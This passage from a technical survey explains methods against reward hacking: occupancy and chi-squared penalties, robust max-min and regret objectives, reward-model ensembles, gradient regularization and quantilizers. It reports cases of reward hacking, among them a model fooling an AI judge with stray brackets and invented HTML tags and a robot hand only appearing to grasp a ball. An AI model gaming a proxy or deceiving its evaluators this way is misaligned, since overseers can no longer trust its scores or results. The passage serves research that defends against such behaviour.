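Subtracting ē changes nothing here, because w(a) − 1 averages zero under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of its factors' root-mean-square values, so the rise is at most σ√χ².

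In the power-grid example, σ is 1.896. The maximizer has a chi-squared divergence of 999, so the bound is 1.896 × 31.6 = 59.94, which is exactly the rise from 0.06 to 60. They match because the error is proportional to the density ratio, and both are zero for every plan except the extreme one. For the quantilizer with q = 0.1, the divergence is 9 and the bound is 5.69, while the actual rise is 0.54. The bound is larger because it also covers other errors with the same average and spread. The worst of these would overrate the good and extreme plans by 5.75 each and underrate routine maintenance by 0.57.

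An agent that knew only the average and spread of the error could do no better than imitate. The proxy's standard deviation is 0.937, so by the same inequality a policy can raise the proxy reward by at most 0.937√χ², while the error might rise by twice as much.

A known correlation tells the agent more. Let R̂ and T̂ be the proxy and true rewards, measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The variance of R̂ − rT̂ is 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². Applying the inequality to this difference and rearranging gives

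gain in T̂ ≥ (1/r) × [gain in R̂ − √(1 − r²) √χ²].

The agent should therefore maximize its average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty. Despite the factor 1/r, a worse proxy lowers the limit on the guaranteed gain. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this gain is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is 0.11 when r is 0.21 and 0.63 when r is 0.9.

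The bound is zero for the reference policy, so an agent that maximizes the bound never does worse than that policy, provided r is right. The agent may not do any better, because for every r there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In other problems, the policy with the highest bound is the best possible.

With r = 0.21, the chi-squared penalty leads the power-grid agent to take the extreme plan 3 percent of the time and the good plan otherwise. The agent's true reward is 2.39 if the flaw is real, compared with at most 1.27 under a KL penalty, which makes the density ratio rise exponentially with the score. Under the chi-squared penalty, the ratio rises only linearly once the score is high enough for the agent to take the action at all, and the extreme plan's ratio is only about 3 times the good plan's.

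*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also recommends chi-squared divergence, for training language models on a fixed set of human preferences. It argues that a KL penalty doesn't make the model pessimistic enough about answers unlike those in the data.

### Occupancy penalties and action penalties

The derivation still works for an agent that acts over many steps if occupancy measures replace the action probabilities. The penalty then depends on how much the agent changes the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. Reinforcement learning for language models usually penalizes changes in the agent's choice of action in each state, which is easier to compute but can miss large changes in which states it visits.

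In the insulin simulator, the proxy gives too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in every choice, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty on actions can fail in this way. In a simple version of their counterexample, an agent almost always starts in a good state and can't return once it moves to a bad one. The reference policy leaves the good state with probability 0.001 per step, and the new policy with probability 0.002. With a discount factor of 0.999, the share of time in the bad state rises from one half to two thirds, although the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions is only 0.0004 nats. If the proxy favours the bad state, a penalty this small won't stop the agent from moving there more often. For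 a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same because it makes only one decision.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate occupancy ratios by training a second network, a discriminator, to tell the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), then lowers the reward for whatever the agent does unusually often compared with the reference policy. They tried many penalty strengths and, for each type of penalty, reported the median true reward over five runs at the best strength.

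| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action penalty | KL occupancy penalty | Chi-squared occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,250 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −48,900 | −47,600 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Penalizing occupancy rather than actions mattered more than the choice of divergence. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, agents with action penalties barely improved on the reference policy, while those with occupancy penalties clearly did. Chi-squared beat KL in three of the four environments, but the difference was large only in the tomato world.

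The chatbot experiment used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. The best scores were close, at 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy. Chi-squared was easier to tune, since it beat the reference policy at five of the nine strengths tried, while KL did so at two. Chi-squared was also more reliable. In every chi-squared run, a separate judge preferred the model's answers to the reference policy's between 52 and 54 percent of the time, but in one KL run that rate fell to 12 percent.

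These comparisons used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, which a designer couldn't do. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) also points out that defences which keep an agent near a trusted policy must trade off suppressing hacking against permitting legitimate improvement. No penalty strength can favour the intended policy over the hack if the intended policy is further from the trusted policy and has a lower proxy reward.

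The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that alternatives to the KL penalty often appear in the literature on language models and then disappear in the next generation of models.

### Finding the worst correlated reward

The bound behind ORPO is valid but often pessimistic, because it comes from an inequality and not from the worst reward that the correlation allows. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve for that reward exactly. Their ambiguity set contains every reward that has a given mean M, standard deviation V and correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Each such reward has the form

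T = M + V × [r R̂ + √(1 − r²) u],

where u has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The imaginary opponent of the max-min rule can choose only u.

Let g be the policy's average R̂, which is its gain in proxy reward in standard deviations. The best straight-line prediction of the density ratio from the proxy is 1 + gR̂. What remains is w − 1 − gR̂, with variance χ² − g². The opponent does the most damage by making u exactly opposite to this remainder, so it penalizes actions that the agent takes more often than their scores would predict. The policy is then worth

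M + V × [r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)].

Liu, Sun and Zheng derive the same result with Lagrange multipliers. M and V don't affect which policy is best, so the agent needs to know only r.

This objective differs from ORPO's in two ways. It weights the penalty more heavily relative to the proxy gain, by a factor of 1/r. But it penalizes χ² − g² instead of χ², so a policy whose density ratio increases linearly with the proxy incurs no penalty, no matter how far it has moved.

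With three plans, only two rewards have the required mean, spread and correlation. One is the feared reward. Under the other, routine maintenance is worth 1.24, the good plan 0.68, and the extreme plan 59.6. The max-min policy takes the extreme plan 2.9 percent of the time and the good plan otherwise, and averages 2.41 under either reward. This is almost the same policy that ORPO's objective selects, but the guaranteed gain over the reference policy is 1.17, about twice the 0.59 from the earlier bound.

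A worst-case reward over thousands of states may be unrealistic, so Liu, Sun and Zheng also offer a linear version for designers who know which features determine the true reward. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The opponent can then choose only the weights, and designers can use the chosen weights to see which features a policy is most likely to neglect.

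### Results in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their method in the same five environments. The table gives true rewards on their original scales. The worst-case values are for the worst reward at the chosen r, measured in standard deviations above or below the reference policy.

| Environment | r | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
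|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policies had better worst-case performance in every environment, by a huge margin in traffic and the pandemic. ORPO earned more true reward in three environments, which is a normal tradeoff for robustness.

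But every worst-case value in the table is negative. The reference policy scores zero under every reward in the set, so imitating it would have given a better guarantee than either method. An agent that maximized the max-min objective would have a worst-case value of at least zero, so training didn't find the best policy for that objective.

When its assumptions held, the linear version stayed above zero even in the worst case, with values of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic for rewards built from the proxy's own features. Those values fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the opponent could use the features of the true reward, which include commuting time in traffic and the political cost of lockdowns in the pandemic. The guarantee is therefore lost if the designer leaves out a feature.

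Part of the improvement over ORPO came from better estimates. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that ORPO's discriminator had too little training to recognize unusual behaviour. Training it longer, with no other change, improved ORPO's worst case for insulin from −27.5 to −8.8.

### What both methods need to know

The results of both methods are sensitive to r. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained max-min policies at nine values of r in every environment except the chatbot. Only 13 of the 36 policies beat the reference policy on true reward. In the tomato world, the true reward was 8.24 at r = 0.4 but 0.16 at r = 0.7. Low values of r also often gave results far worse than the reference policy's, although the greater caution should have moved the agent closer to imitating that policy. This again suggests that the training was unreliable.

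Designers could estimate r by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, then use the low end of a confidence interval. For a learned reward model, Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε. Both approaches can miss rare errors. If the sample did not include the extreme plan, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, the penalty would be zero, and the agent would take the extreme plan every time. Even with an estimate of 0.9, an agent optimizing ORPO's objective would take it 6 percent of the time and get a true reward of 0.80, which is worse than imitation.

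When r is unknown, Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest minimizing the largest regret over its possible values, though they haven't tested this.

The agent must also avoid states and actions that the reference policy never reaches. The correlation provides no information about them, so the opponent can make their rewards arbitrarily low, and the chi-squared divergence is infinite if the agent's policy reaches them. If nobody had ever repaired the weak spot in the power grid, neither method would allow the agent to repair it, however good the repair would be.

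In practice, the agent can break this rule without anyone noticing, because it relies on a network, the discriminator, to recognize unfamiliar situations. In traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04 percent of its time in states and actions that the discriminator identified as new, and the max-min policy spent none. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, the discriminator found nothing new under any policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect that it may have missed rare events.

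### Matching the penalty to the error

A cap on density ratios, a KL penalty and a chi-squared penalty suit different beliefs about the errors. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where errors exceed x with probability 1/x² and average 2, a KL penalty fails because the average of exp(e/λ) is infinite. A chi-squared penalty also fails because the variance is infinite, but a cap of 10 keeps the average error at or below 20. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x³ instead, a KL penalty still fails for the same reason, but the standard deviation is 0.87, so raising the average error by 20 takes a chi-squared divergence of at least 533.

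The cap can tolerate such heavy tails only because it assumes the proxy never underrates an action, whereas KL and chi-squared allow for errors in both directions.

The last column of the table applies each limit to the quantilizer with q = 0.1, whose actual average error is 0.6 if the flaw is real. The KL figure uses a λ of about 9, the value that gives the tightest limit.

| Measure of distance | What the agent knows about errors under the reference policy | Limit on the average error under the new policy | Limit for the quantilizer |
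|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | Never negative, with an average of at most k | k × largest w | 0.6 |
| KL divergence | The average of exp(e/λ) is at most N | λ KL + λ log N | 25.9 |
| Chi-squared divergence | Average ē and standard deviation at most σ | ē + σ√χ² | 5.75 |

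## Robust rewards and worst-case regret in language-model training

Many reward errors for chatbots come from one source, a reward model trained on human comparisons. Researchers can therefore measure how these errors grow during training and try to correct the reward itself.

To train a reward model, developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. A neural network then learns to give each response y a score R(y) such that

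P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(y₁) − R(y₂)))).

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. A response that scores 1 point above another should win 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points above should win 88 percent. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point for each prompt. The annotators usually judge responses from an early version of the language model, and as training continues, the model's responses look less and less like the ones they judged.

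### Measuring over-optimization

Asking people to judge a model's responses at every stage of training would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against these proxies. As a language model moved away from its starting point, its proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell.

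Simple formulas fitted the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score is

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects the later losses. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and the second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

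Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized against further before the gold score fell. The size of the language model mattered little, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the two methods need different limits. The KL penalty worked like early stopping in these experiments, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

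They also used the curves to work out which kind of Goodhart effect made the gold score fall. Independent, normally distributed noise would only have slowed the score's rise, so they attributed the fall mainly to extremal errors on unfamiliar responses.

Later researchers found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

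Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M).

In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of these exceeds the average by at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. A policy that moves K nats from the reference policy can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The budget for K should therefore grow with log M, so doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.69 nats. Doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

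Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score. Log M explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two, but it clearly rules out growth proportional to M or √M. The theory explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. It assumes that the proxy is right on average given the data, however hard the agent optimizes it, which is not true of real reward models.

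### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model overrates a response by accident, others may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Using the lowest score is a form of the max-min rule that picks the worst reward separately for each response.

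Suppose five reward models all score the good plan at 4, while four of them score the extreme plan at 10 and the fifth scores it at −5. The extreme plan's average is 7, so an agent that uses the average chooses it. Its lowest score is −5, and its average minus half the variance of 36 is −11. The good plan scores 4 by both of these cautious measures, so an agent that uses either one chooses the good plan.

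In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, both cautious scores eliminated over-optimization. All three methods improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model, or up to about 75 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, the plain average still led to over-optimization. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores only reduced over-optimization, and Coste and colleagues needed to add a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times larger to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

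If all five reward models score the extreme plan at 10, the average and the lowest score are both 10 and the variance is zero, so none of the three methods helps. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found several such shared errors in reward models trained on real data. They built two kinds of ensemble. In one, the five members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. In the other, each member also had its own pretraining run, which is expensive but makes the members more varied.

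On a summarization task, best-of-n sampling with a single large reward model produced summaries that beat the starting model's 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and one with separate pretraining to 90 percent. But even separate pretraining did not prevent these failures:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data.
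- Summaries roughly doubled in length when the reward was for quality.
- Summaries became shorter and left out numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy.

Every member of the ensemble gave these habits high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They also ran into the zero-point problem: one member can give the lowest score only because it scores every response to a prompt low. To address this, they added a term to the training loss that keeps the scores in each pair close to zero on average.

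Much of the later work aims to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for an uncertainty estimate that needs only one reward model. Other approaches, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, share most of the network between members, average their parameters, or send each response to a few specialized parts of one model. Sharing the network reduces the resources an ensemble needs, but sending responses to specialized parts generally increases the computation needed for scoring. Sharing more of the network also does not remove errors common to all members.

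### From worst-case value to worst-case regret

An ensemble covers only a few reward functions. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead guards against every reward function within a certain distance of the proxy.

They allow for different people having different rewards, so their ambiguity set contains probability distributions over reward functions. Wasserstein distance measures how far each distribution is from certainty that the proxy is right, as the least average cost of changing one into the other. Only the average reward of each response affects the choice of policy, which makes the set much simpler. In the version they use for training, it contains every reward T with

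Σ |T(a) − R(a)| ≤ δ,

where the sum covers all possible responses to a prompt. The ambiguity budget δ is thus the total error that an imaginary opponent can distribute among the responses.

Suppose first that the agent maximizes its worst-case value. The opponent lowers the score of the response that the agent chooses most often, so the agent maximizes

Σ π(a) R(a) − δ × max π(a).

The penalty depends on the largest probability, not on which response has it. The best policy chooses evenly among the top k responses, where k grows with δ. It ignores most of the proxy's ranking, including the order within those k responses, even though a reward model trained on comparisons learns mainly how to rank responses.

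Wang and colleagues therefore minimize the largest regret, the gap between the agent's policy and the best policy for the same true reward. The opponent's best move is now to raise the score of a single response that the agent neglects. If it adds δ to response i, the best policy always chooses i and gets R(i) + δ, while the agent gets its old average plus δπ(i). The worst-case regret is therefore

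δ + maxᵢ [R(i) − δπ(i)] − Σ π(a) R(a).

The opponent picks the response with the highest value of R(i) − δπ(i), which has a high proxy score and too little probability.

Suppose the power-grid agent can respond only with its extreme, good or ordinary plan, whose proxy rewards are 10, 4 and 1, and δ is 10. If the agent always takes the extreme plan, R(i) − δπ(i) is 0 for that plan, 4 for the good plan and 1 for the ordinary one. The opponent then raises the good plan's reward, and the agent's regret is 4. The agent can lower this regret by sometimes taking the good plan, until R(i) − δπ(i) is the same for the extreme and good plans. Both values are 2 (10 − 8 and 4 − 2) when the agent takes the extreme plan 80 percent of the time and the good plan 20 percent. This mix reduces the worst-case regret to 3.2. The agent never takes the ordinary plan, because its value is already lower, at 1.

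Wang and colleagues call this water-filling. Every response except the top one gets probability max(R(i) − t, 0) / δ, where t is a threshold, and the top response gets the rest. As δ grows, t falls and more responses get some probability.

| Budget δ | Best worst-case value: extreme / good / ordinary | Lowest worst-case regret: extreme / good / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
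| 10 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 80% / 20% / 0% |
| 20 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 58% / 28% / 13% |
| 60 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 42% / 32% / 27% |

The regret policy relies more on the proxy's ranking of responses than the worst-case-value policy does, which helps only if that ranking is right. Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward ranks responses the same way, the regret policy never has a lower average true reward than the worst-case-value policy. But in that case, always choosing the top-ranked response would do better than either policy, because both hedge against errors in the ranking.

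If the feared flaw in the extreme plan is real, the ranking is wrong. The ambiguity set includes this flaw only when δ is at least 60. At δ = 60, the average true reward is −19.3 for the regret policy and −15 for the worst-case-value policy, both far below the 4 that the agent would get from the good plan. Both rules hedge by spreading probability across responses. They ignore the reference policy, so they don't account for how rarely people choose the extreme plan. For a language model, spreading probability evenly over every possible string would produce random text.

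### The reward bonus

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to calculate the water-filling policy, but Wang and colleagues turn the idea into a small change to training. In the simplest version, the response with the highest R(i) − δπ(i) gets a bonus of δ. If the power-grid agent always took the extreme plan, for example, the good plan would score 14 during training instead of 4. Training would then make the good plan more likely until another plan had the highest R(i) − δπ(i) and got the bonus instead.

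The model sees only a few sampled responses at a time, and the one that should get the bonus may not be among them. The main version therefore spreads the bonus, giving each response a share proportional to

exp((R(i) − δπ(i)) / τ),

where τ controls how evenly the bonus is spread. The algorithm estimates these shares from groups of 16 responses, rescales the tiny probabilities of long texts within each group, and then runs GRPO as usual. It needs no extra models and almost no extra computation.

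Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, trained on 20,000 pairs that a larger gold model had labelled. The proxy and the gold model agreed on 85.7 percent of new pairs. They ran each method with five random seeds, and the table shows its highest gold score, measured as the gain over the initial model.

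| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, an older standard algorithm | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Maximizing worst-case value did worse than using no correction, which supports the argument that it is too cautious here. But minimizing worst-case regret beat GRPO only with the spread bonus and growing budget. The poor results for ensembles are hard to compare with the earlier studies because the five ensemble members here were different small models, not copies of the main proxy.

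Wang and colleagues suggest setting an initial budget by scoring a pilot sample with both the proxy and the gold model, then increasing it as the policy's KL divergence from the initial model grows. In the best run, the budget was 10 times a running estimate of that divergence. They chose this multiplier, the largest they tried, and τ = 2 from a grid of settings, using the gold model to judge the results on held-out prompts. Part of the lead over GRPO may come from this search. A designer without a gold model would need human ratings of the policy's new responses to tune the budget this way.

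The benefit also depended on the proxy's quality. When Wang and colleagues used a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 percent of pairs, the methods performed similarly.

### Does a KL penalty leave the objective unrepaired?

Wang and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge. In their view, it only limits the damage from a bad proxy by keeping the policy close to its starting point, while their method corrects the reward itself.

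The first half of this claim fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like early stopping. The second half overstates the contrast, because a KL penalty also amounts to altering the reward. By the duality argument for KL-regularized learning, the penalty subtracts λ log w(a) from each action's score, while the regret method adds a bonus. Both corrections use only proxy scores and the policy's probabilities, so neither contains new information about which responses the proxy overrates. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the new information came from the gold model, which the researchers used to choose the budget. Designers could also use a gold model to choose the strength of a KL penalty.

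Wang and colleagues don't test the claim in their experiments, because they set the KL penalty to zero in every run, including the GRPO and PPO baselines. Their method still relies on KL divergence to set its budget, and they justify this with the same kind of inequality that limits the average error under a KL penalty.

In the three-plan example, the KL penalty protects against the feared flaw better than the regret rule does. With the penalty at λ = 10.5, the agent takes the extreme plan about 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent under the regret rule at δ = 60. The regret rule does better when the reference policy rarely produces good responses and the proxy ranks them correctly.

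### Gradient regularization

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) leave the reward unchanged and steer training towards policies for which the proxy is likely to be accurate. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy, where a small change in a response causes a large jump in its score. For example, a wrong answer might get a high score from an AI judge because of odd formatting. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses, such a jump must be an error in the proxy.

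They therefore penalize the squared length of the gradient, the vector that shows how quickly the average proxy reward changes as the model's parameters change. The agent maximizes

J(φ) − γ ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the parameters, J for the average proxy reward and γ for the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. This raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

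Ackermann and colleagues compared the method with a KL penalty, tuning the strength of both. The first three rows of the table show how often a model's response beat a reference response. The last two rows show accuracy on school mathematics problems when the reward came from an AI judge that had the correct answers.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
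| Following instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Following instructions, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Following instructions, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with AI judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with AI judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5 percent of the problems before training, so training without a penalty almost destroyed that ability. In a similar run, the smaller model learned to fool the judge by adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the worst of this, which shows that a hedge can be useful even if it repairs nothing. When a fixed rule checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent, while the gradient penalty raised it to 56.2 percent.

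They also tried regularly resetting the reference policy to the current policy. In theory, several resets give the same optimal policy as a weaker KL penalty with the original reference. But in a summarization test with a gold model, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed penalty did as well. The final policy can therefore depend on the course of training as well as on the objective. Long training between resets reduced the gradient, and the reward model became more accurate on the responses the policy was then writing.

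The theory assumes that actions vary continuously, but text is discrete. More seriously, a proxy can be wrong over a wide, flat region, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could steer training towards such a region, though they saw no case of this in their experiments. Shared errors like those in the ensemble study, such as a general preference for longer summaries, might also be wide and flat. If the proxy overrates every version of the power-grid agent's extreme plan by about 60, there is no sharp peak to trigger the gradient penalty.

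### What a gold reward model leaves out

Comparing a proxy with a gold model shows how the proxy differs from another reward function, but not how either differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues identify this as the main limitation of their work. Labellers may choose a response that only looks right. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. If a gold model has learned the same mistake from labellers, it gives the agent higher scores as the agent gets better at deceiving people.

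Coste and colleagues also report that human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75 percent of comparisons, and they simulated this by making a quarter of the labels wrong. Randomly wrong labels tend to cancel out as the data grow, but errors that many people share don't. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that human raters give too much credit to stylistic features such as an assertive tone. They define the true reward as an average over users, which also hides cases where a response helps most people and seriously harms a few.

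The choice of evaluator can hide reward hacking too. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained models with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and then with a language model not trained on those data. The second evaluator detected more cases in which further training made responses worse. Most gold-model experiments resemble the first test, because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels. Aouad and colleagues, who used the largest gold model of these studies, list tests with human preferences among their future work.

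## Applying the rules over many steps

A rule that keeps each choice safe may not keep a sequence of choices safe. Suppose the power-grid agent uses a quantilizer with q = 0.1 for ten choices in a row. For each choice, it picks any given plan at most 10 times as often as the reference policy does. But these factors multiply, so it may follow a particular sequence of ten plans up to 10¹⁰ times as often.

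If each choice has its own hidden cost and the costs add up, as Taylor assumed when studying repeated choices, the total still averages at most 10 times what it would be under the reference policy. The limit is much weaker when harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose each repair under the good plan takes one power line out of service, and the grid collapses only if ten lines are out at once. The reference policy chooses ten repairs in a row about once in 11 billion sequences. The quantilizer takes the good plan 99 percent of the time, so it chooses ten in a row in 90 percent of sequences. Although no single choice looked dangerous, the limit on hidden cost has risen from 10 times to ten billion times the reference policy's average.

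The agent can restore the original limit by treating all ten choices as one action. It ranks complete sequences by total proxy reward and samples from the top tenth under the reference policy. Ten repairs in a row then happen at most 10 times as often as under the reference policy, which is still less than once in a billion sequences.

This protection greatly reduces the reward. Over ten choices, imitation averages 13.1 points, and the agent averages 40.6 when it chooses step by step. When it chooses among whole sequences, it averages only 19.0, because even the best tenth of the reference policy's sequences consist mostly of routine maintenance. To match 40.6, it would need a q of about two in ten million, which would mean searching through millions of sequences, and nearly all of those it kept would include the extreme plan.

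The search is even harder when the right choice depends on events, because the agent then has to compare policies that each specify a response to every situation. With three plans to choose from in each of only 20 situations, there are about 3.5 billion policies.

### Quantilizing over states

Another method needs less computation but applies to finite Markov decision processes. These are problems with a limited number of states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The method assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties, one for each state the agent visits, and that these penalties average at most k under the reference policy.

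Let d(s) be the discounted share of time that the agent's policy spends in state s, and d₀(s) the share under the reference policy. The imaginary opponent puts the whole penalty on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor. The agent therefore maximizes

Σ d(s) R(s) − k × max d(s)/d₀(s).

This is the earlier quantilizer formula, with time spent in states replacing the probabilities of actions. The agent has to travel between states, so it can't divide its time among them however it likes. The solution, called a quantilal policy, is therefore not simply the top fraction of states.

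The travel restrictions are linear, since the time flowing into each state must match the time spent there. The cap on each state's share of the time is also linear, so linear programming can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The agent can choose its action based only on its current state, but it may have to choose randomly. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy also depends on where the agent starts, because the starting point affects how much time the reference policy spends in each state.

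In the grid example, this works if the state includes the number of lines out of service. The reference policy almost never reaches the state with ten lines out, so the cap keeps the agent away from it. If the state omits that number, the guarantee doesn't cover the collapse. The agent must also know how its actions change the state. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, so there are far too many states for a polynomial-time algorithm to help. Each complete text is its own final state, and the method amounts to quantilizing over whole texts.

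### Many routes to the same flaw

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* considers an agent that has no trusted policy but knows that its reward signal is wrong in at most c of its n states. Some limit like this is necessary because the agent can't determine the true reward from experience alone. For any true reward between 0 and 1, the opposite reward combined with a suitable corruption produces exactly the same observations.

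In the simple version, the agent can reach any state and stay there. It explores, lists the states with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and remains in it. The paper assumes that high rewards are common, so that at least (1 − δ)n states make the list. The chance of picking a corrupt one is then at most c/((1 − δ)n), and any other state on the list is truly worth at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(c/n), which limits the average regret per step to

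1 − (1 − √(c/n))².

If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for corruption.

Most tasks don't let an agent collect reward by standing still, so it has to choose among policies instead of states. Sampling from the highest-scoring policies would fail if one corrupt state had a high reward and many ways in and out, because most of those policies would be different routes to that state. Adding randomness to the choice of actions has a similar weakness. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher score, an agent that mostly favours high-scoring actions but sometimes picks at random ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time.

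The general version therefore groups policies by the states that supply their reward. It searches for policies whose sets of states don't overlap, with each state in a set supplying a similar minimum share of the reward. It then picks a state at random from all the sets combined and follows the policy whose set contains that state.

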